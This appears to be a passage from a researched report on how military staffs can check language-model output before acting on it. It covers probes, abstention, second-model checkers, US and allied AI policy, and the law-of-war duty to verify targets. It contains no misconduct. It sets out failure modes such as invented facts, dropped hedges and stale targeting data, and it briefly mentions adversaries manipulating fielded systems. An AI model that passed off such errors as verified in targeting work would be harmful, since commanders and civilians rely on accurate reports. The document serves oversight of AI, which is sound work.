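The score that takes the least computation is the model's own stated confidence. In the tests by Li and colleagues, this had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.68 on questions and 0.51 to 0.56 on summaries. A staff can use past results to correct stated confidence. If claims stated with 90% confidence have been right 70% of the time, the software can display 70% instead. This improves calibration, but it doesn't help the officer tell true claims from false ones. For example, a model that gives every claim 80% confidence and is right 80% of the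 time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show the officer which 20% of the claims are false.

More accurate scores require access to the model's internal calculations. A probe is a small program trained on these calculations, using answers that people or other models have marked as right or wrong. One such method reached 0.74 to 0.81 on questions and 0.70 to 0.78 on retrieved documents, but only 0.57 to 0.67 on summaries. A headquarters could build a probe for an open-weight model such as Nemotron, but not for ChatGPT unless OpenAI provided access.

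Probes also work less well on unfamiliar material. When Tan and colleagues trained them on one of two question sets and tested them on the other, their average AUROC on self-consistent errors fell from 0.81 to 0.75. A probe trained on exercise reports might similarly lose accuracy on wartime reports.

Developers can instead train the model itself to abstain. Scoring rules reward abstaining when they penalise wrong answers, as does the t/(1−t) penalty proposed by Kalai and colleagues. In October 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, the cautious Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 17 fewer false answers per 100 questions than Claude Fable 5.1, but also about nine fewer correct ones. The test gave the models no documents, so neither figure predicts how often they would abstain when summarising a file.

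### A second model as checker

A model can check another model's output by answering the same question independently or by comparing a claim with the cited passage. A model can also review its own work, but it may repeat its mistake. When Tan and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true, the AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.75.

Different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer to a question every time, Llama 3.1-70B also gave that answer consistently in only 9.6% of cases. Staff who compared the two models' answers would therefore have seen some disagreement on most of these questions. The figure covers one pair of models and excludes questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time.

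Tan and colleagues used this to improve their probes. They had a second model process the first one's answer, trained a probe on the second model's internal calculations and combined its score with the score from the first model's probe. For probes tested on unfamiliar questions, the average AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

The gain came partly from using a stronger model as the checker. In one set of tests, the first model's own probe scored 0.825, and a probe on the much larger Llama 3.1-70B scored 0.874. Combining the two raised the score only to 0.879. A probe on a small Llama model did slightly worse than the first model's, but combining those two still raised the score to 0.845. A different model can add information even if it is no better, though a larger one helps more.

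Chakrabarti used a second, stronger model to adjust the first model's output as it was generated. The second model calculated its own probability for each possible next token. Where the two models diverged sharply, software lowered the probability of the tokens with unusually large disagreement. This reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74% across six models. These figures come from the best setting for each model, so they probably overstate the reduction a user would get with a setting chosen in advance. The method also requires running both models at once and having access to their probabilities, which most commercial chatbots don't fully provide.

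A second model does not protect against an error in the documents given to both models. If the patrol reported the wrong village, both will name that village, and their agreement will make the report look more reliable than it is. To catch the error, the staff needs a second source, such as a drone image. Two models may also repeat the same false claim because they were trained on much of the same public text.

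Magesh and colleagues graded the legal tools' answers by hand, rather than letting the tools check themselves, because the work required a close reading of each source. When a fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers, the grades matched in only 85% of cases. So when an automatic checker and an officer disagree about whether a report supports a claim, the checker is not always wrong.

### Which check fits which failure?

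The following matches come mostly from how the checks work, since few trials have measured them by type of failure.

| Failure | Checks most likely to help | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Retrieval with citations, and a second model that compares each claim with the cited passage | A real citation that both models misread |
| Unsupported inference | A second model that looks for evidence against the conclusion, and agreement between samples | A plausible conclusion that every sample repeats |
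| Omission | A list of the reports that went in, and a second model that looks for each important point in the summary | A warning that neither model treats as important |
| Lost uncertainty | Required fields for source and confidence, which software copies from the original | A hedge that appears only in the report's free text |
| Stale information | A rule that flags observations older than a set age | An old observation with a new date |
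| Unworkable plan | Rules and a simulator | A wrong number in the tables, a missing rule or a plan that ignores the commander's intent |
| Output variation | Repeated and reworded questions | A wrong answer that never varies |

To catch a case like Minab, a check for stale information would have to measure age from the date when somebody last observed the site. A rule that measured age from the last review might have passed the building's entry, because staff had reviewed it several times.

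The checks in several rows depend on the staff keeping the original reports. A program can't restore a "possibly" that a lower headquarters has already removed, and a second model that receives only the summary can't find what the summary left out.

Tests on military tasks cover only some of these checks, and none gives a clear measure of how many errors a check removes. The COA-GPT experiment ran plans in a simulator but measured their scores, not how many faulty plans the simulator exposed. In the CAE trial, retrieval from US Army manuals did not prevent the assistant's mistakes about the entrance and the second armed unit, because the manuals could not have contained either fact.

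In their test of repeated crisis advice, Shrivastava and colleagues used BERTScore for their main results, but also tried grouping answers by whether each implies the other, as semantic entropy does. The five models' answers varied less when the question concerned one incident, a ship's misfire that had killed Chinese personnel, than when it concerned the whole crisis. The researchers suggest that the narrower question left fewer reasonable responses. They had no answer key, so they couldn't tell whether the advice that varied most was also the worst.

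There appear to be no published military trials that measure how much abstention or checking by a second model reduces errors. A headquarters could measure this itself by running the checks on old reports whose false claims it has since identified.

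## What do military rules require before such output is acted on?

The main public US policies on military AI hold commanders responsible for how they use a model's output, but they don't tell an officer which checks to run before acting on it. Their clearest rule on checking output applies to AI-written code. The law of war requires commanders to verify targets as far as they feasibly can, but that duty applies to attacks, and much of what a planning staff writes is about routes, fuel and timing.

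### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In this document the Department of War (2026) commits itself to moving fast. Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want it to do. Four of his orders affect how much testing a model gets before a staff uses it:

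- New models: the department should have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release.
- Obstacles: officials have to eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes testing and certification. This could mean removing obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth counts some testing rules as obstacles.
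- Waivers: a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that don't come from a statute.
- Contracts: officials had 180 days to add wording that lets the department put a vendor's AI to "any lawful use".

Officials also have to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. They could count errors as an effect on missions, but the strategy doesn't require an error rate. Its one passage on truthfulness is about ideology. Hegseth rejects models whose "tuning" keeps them from giving objectively truthful answers, and he orders benchmarks for objectivity. A model could pass a test for political slant and still invent facts, such as the load limit of a bridge.

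The strategy's public text does not require users to check a model's output, but its classified annex may contain further instructions.

### What the White House replaced

President Trump signed a broader order on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject, "and associated guidance". It doesn't list that guidance, so it is hard to tell from outside exactly which older safeguards have ended. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the order reverses several oversight requirements from the Biden years.

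NSPM-11 still calls for testing and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It also addresses one cause of output variation by requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially change an AI system that forces depend on. This would help a staff only if someone told its officers about the change.

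Trump left most of the detail to later documents. By 3 September, officials had to revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and write a policy for governing AI in national security systems. By 3 October, they had to set up training that covers the limitations of current models and submit standard methods for testing AI. That policy and those methods could contain the checking rules that NSPM-11 lacks.

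### Does the autonomous weapons directive cover planning tools?

The best-known Pentagon rule on military AI is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which is due for revision. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). No newer version seems to have been reported.

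Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" and leaves the definition of a weapon system to the department's general dictionary.

| Use of AI | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot summarises patrol reports | No, because it isn't a weapon system |
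| A model drafts a course of action for the northern ford | No, for the same reason |
| Software in a missile launcher points out possible targets to its operator | Yes, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon |
| Software at headquarters proposes targets, and officers assign them to different weapons | Unclear, because it does similar work but is separate from the weapons |
| A drone finds and attacks tanks without asking anyone | Yes, and senior officials normally have to approve it before development and again before use |

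The fourth row describes a system like the Maven Smart System. If the directive covered it, the department would have to test it realistically, monitor whether changes required new tests, and let the relevant staff audit its data sources. Such an audit might have exposed the outdated entry behind the Minab strike. But most of these duties fall on designers and testers. The people who use a weapon must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, but the directive doesn't specify how many sources they must check or how long they must spend checking them.

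Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the gap a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, asking how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" (Gallego, 2026).

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a wider definition that would cover any software agent able to select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, although the software that commands them increasingly chooses the targets. A summarising tool would fall outside this definition because an officer still decides what to do with the summary. But CSIS also writes that any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill" should be covered, a much broader test that could include the tool. To be useful, a revised directive would have to adopt one of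 these two tests. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes a smaller change, tightening the definitions of terms that people routinely confuse.

The directive also repeats five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. The first says personnel must use appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for how they use AI. Lyngaas describes these principles as guidance on AI generally, so they are the closest thing to a duty on someone reading an AI-generated summary. Their current status is less certain, because Hegseth's strategy requires officials to align all existing AI guidance with it.

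### A rule for code

The Pentagon has written a much more specific rule for software. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, signed an instruction on 31 August 2026 that took effect on 8 September, as Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* gives its main requirements:

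- developers treat AI-generated code as unverified input and remain fully accountable for it;
- they review it for logical errors, subtle bugs and safety problems before adding it to a program;
- a person approves any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to security or safety;
- the team keeps a record of the models, versions and significant datasets it used.

If an officer asks a model to write a program that calculates when the tanks will reach the ford, this instruction requires someone to review the program. The instruction doesn't apply if the officer asks the model for the arrival time directly and pastes the answer into the plan, even though a wrong time would disrupt the plan just as much.

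The same requirements would suit intelligence reports. If the analyst who reported on the Chinese ship's cargo had been required to name the model and treat its answer as unverified, later readers would have known to ask for the manifest. American analysts who use a chatbot must still follow ICD 203, which requires them to identify their sources, but naming the sources doesn't necessarily reveal that a chatbot interpreted them.

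### What officials told CNN

Analysts and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. The Indian Express, which relays their account, reports that different systems operate under different rules and safeguards. One source familiar with current policy said there was little clear guidance on preventing AI-assisted targeting from killing civilians or friendly troops.

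The public documents fit this account. NSPM-11 ordered a common governance policy and standard test methods, which would have been unnecessary if the agencies already had adequate ones. The officials' claim still allows for individual agencies having strict rules of their own, some of which may be classified. But when a report moves between agencies, a reader in Hawaii can't tell how carefully an analyst in Florida had to check a chatbot's answer unless the report includes that information or both work under the same rule.

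### Britain and NATO

American allies use similar general wording. According to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, Britain's policy JSP 936 (version 1.1, November 2024) calls for "appropriate human oversight". A related British document refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's 2021 principles, revised in July 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

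None of these phrases defines "appropriate". That is partly sensible, since a brigade under fire and a staff planning next month's exercise need different amounts of checking. But someone lower in the chain of command still has to turn the word into a specific instruction, such as "open the original report before you enter a target". Without one, an officer who reads every source and an officer who glances at the summary can both be following the policy.

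Eurasia Review notes that NATO's revised AI strategy also emphasises traceability, reliability and testing that works across national systems. Traceability would be especially useful in an alliance. For example, when a Polish staff summarises a British report and sends the summary to an American headquarters, the Americans can check a doubtful sentence only if the summary still links it to the British original.

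### The duty to verify a target

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, underlies these policies. Under Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to avoid or at least reduce harm to civilians. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Four days after Trump signed NSPM-11, a Department of War memo on public affairs, *DTM-26-001* (2026), still cited the department's law-of-war directive and its instruction on civilian harm, which suggests that both remained in force.

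Lyngaas reports that the law sets no explicit limit on where armed forces may use AI in targeting. This gives the phrase "any lawful use" a wide meaning. Once vendors accept that phrase, the main remaining restraints are general law and the department's own rules.

How the duty applies to a summary depends on what else the staff could have done. Suppose a model's summary places an enemy command post in a village school, but the original is an informant's report from three weeks ago that the post is "possibly" there.

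- If the strike is planned for tomorrow, the staff has time to open the report and send a drone. A commander who relied on the summary alone would find that hard to defend.
- If someone is firing rockets at the brigade from the schoolyard, the staff has minutes. The commander may have to rely on what an observer can see, and still has to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

The protocol also requires an attacker to presume that a school does not serve a military purpose when this is in doubt. A summary that drops "possibly" hides the doubt that should trigger this presumption, so a commander could break the rule without knowing that it applied.

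Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of the school strike in Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. The answer would depend partly on what the commander knew about the tool. If tests had shown that it often left out hedges from its summaries, relying on its summary would be less reasonable. If nobody had tested it, the commander would have little basis for trusting it. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use.

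AI can also make more precautions feasible. Searching 300 reports for any mention of a school may take seconds, so it is harder for a staff with such a tool to argue that it had no time to look.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, has argued since 2019 that AI should support, not replace, human judgement in decisions that endanger lives. The Trump administration's NSPM-11 instead emphasizes AI's potential to "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". These positions agree where a tool gives a commander better information, but conflict if a machine becomes more accurate than the person reviewing its output. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI that outperformed them did worse, on average, than the AI alone, which supports the case for relying on the machine. But their experiments did not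 involve attacks, and accuracy alone doesn't settle how many civilian deaths a target could justify.

Much of a staff's work also falls outside this duty. If a model gives the wrong load limit for a bridge and the bridge collapses under a column of tanks, no one has attacked a civilian target, so the staff needs its own rule for such errors.

### Does checking cost too much time?

Hegseth argues for speed because rivals are adopting AI too, and because units improve their tools fastest by using them and reporting problems within days. CSIS adds that Russia already uses fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learns from every engagement. It argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as a move from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

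Learning from mistakes works well when users can see them, as when a form with the wrong date comes back the same afternoon. But users won't discover a false claim about a ship's cargo until someone reads the manifest or opens a container. Corn compares the present approach to sprinting "as fast as we can with scissors", although he grants that the question is partly how slowly a country can safely go. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy group, accuses the White House of paying lip service to civil liberties.

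Gallego argues that haste could reduce American power as well as harm civilians. If an AI-related accident killed people in a country that hosts US forces, its government might close bases or airspace. An enemy could try to cause such an accident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Some members of Congress want binding limits, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a first step, a Senate panel's approval of rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Those rules don't bind the Pentagon unless they become law.

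Part of the disagreement comes from thinking of different situations. A check is worth its delay when

p × c × L > D

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, c is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss from acting on it and D is the cost of waiting. If 2% of outputs are wrong and a check catches 90% of the errors, checking pays when the loss is more than about 56 times the cost of the delay. Waiting half an hour before boarding a cargo ship usually costs little, while a clash with China could cost an enormous amount. For a missile that will hit in 40 seconds, the same half hour would cost everything. A single rule for both would be wrong for one of them.

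Testing a model before use takes less time than the dispute suggests. If 300 representative answers contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Checking them at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, which fits within Hegseth's 30 days. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free answers and 500 hours, or about a month's work for three people. Every new model would need the same test. CSIS also wants systems evaluated to find where they fail, and proposes using them in training and exercises first to gain experience.

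Checks during an operation can also be quick. According to a diplomatic account cited in a Eurasia Review article, built-in checks exposed the false missile alarm of 1979 in less than six minutes. The article proposes exercises to test whether today's headquarters would do as well. Exercise directors would remove the label that marks a report as fictional, replay an old briefing or send in contradictory reports, then record what the software blocked, what reached a person and how quickly the staff regained control.
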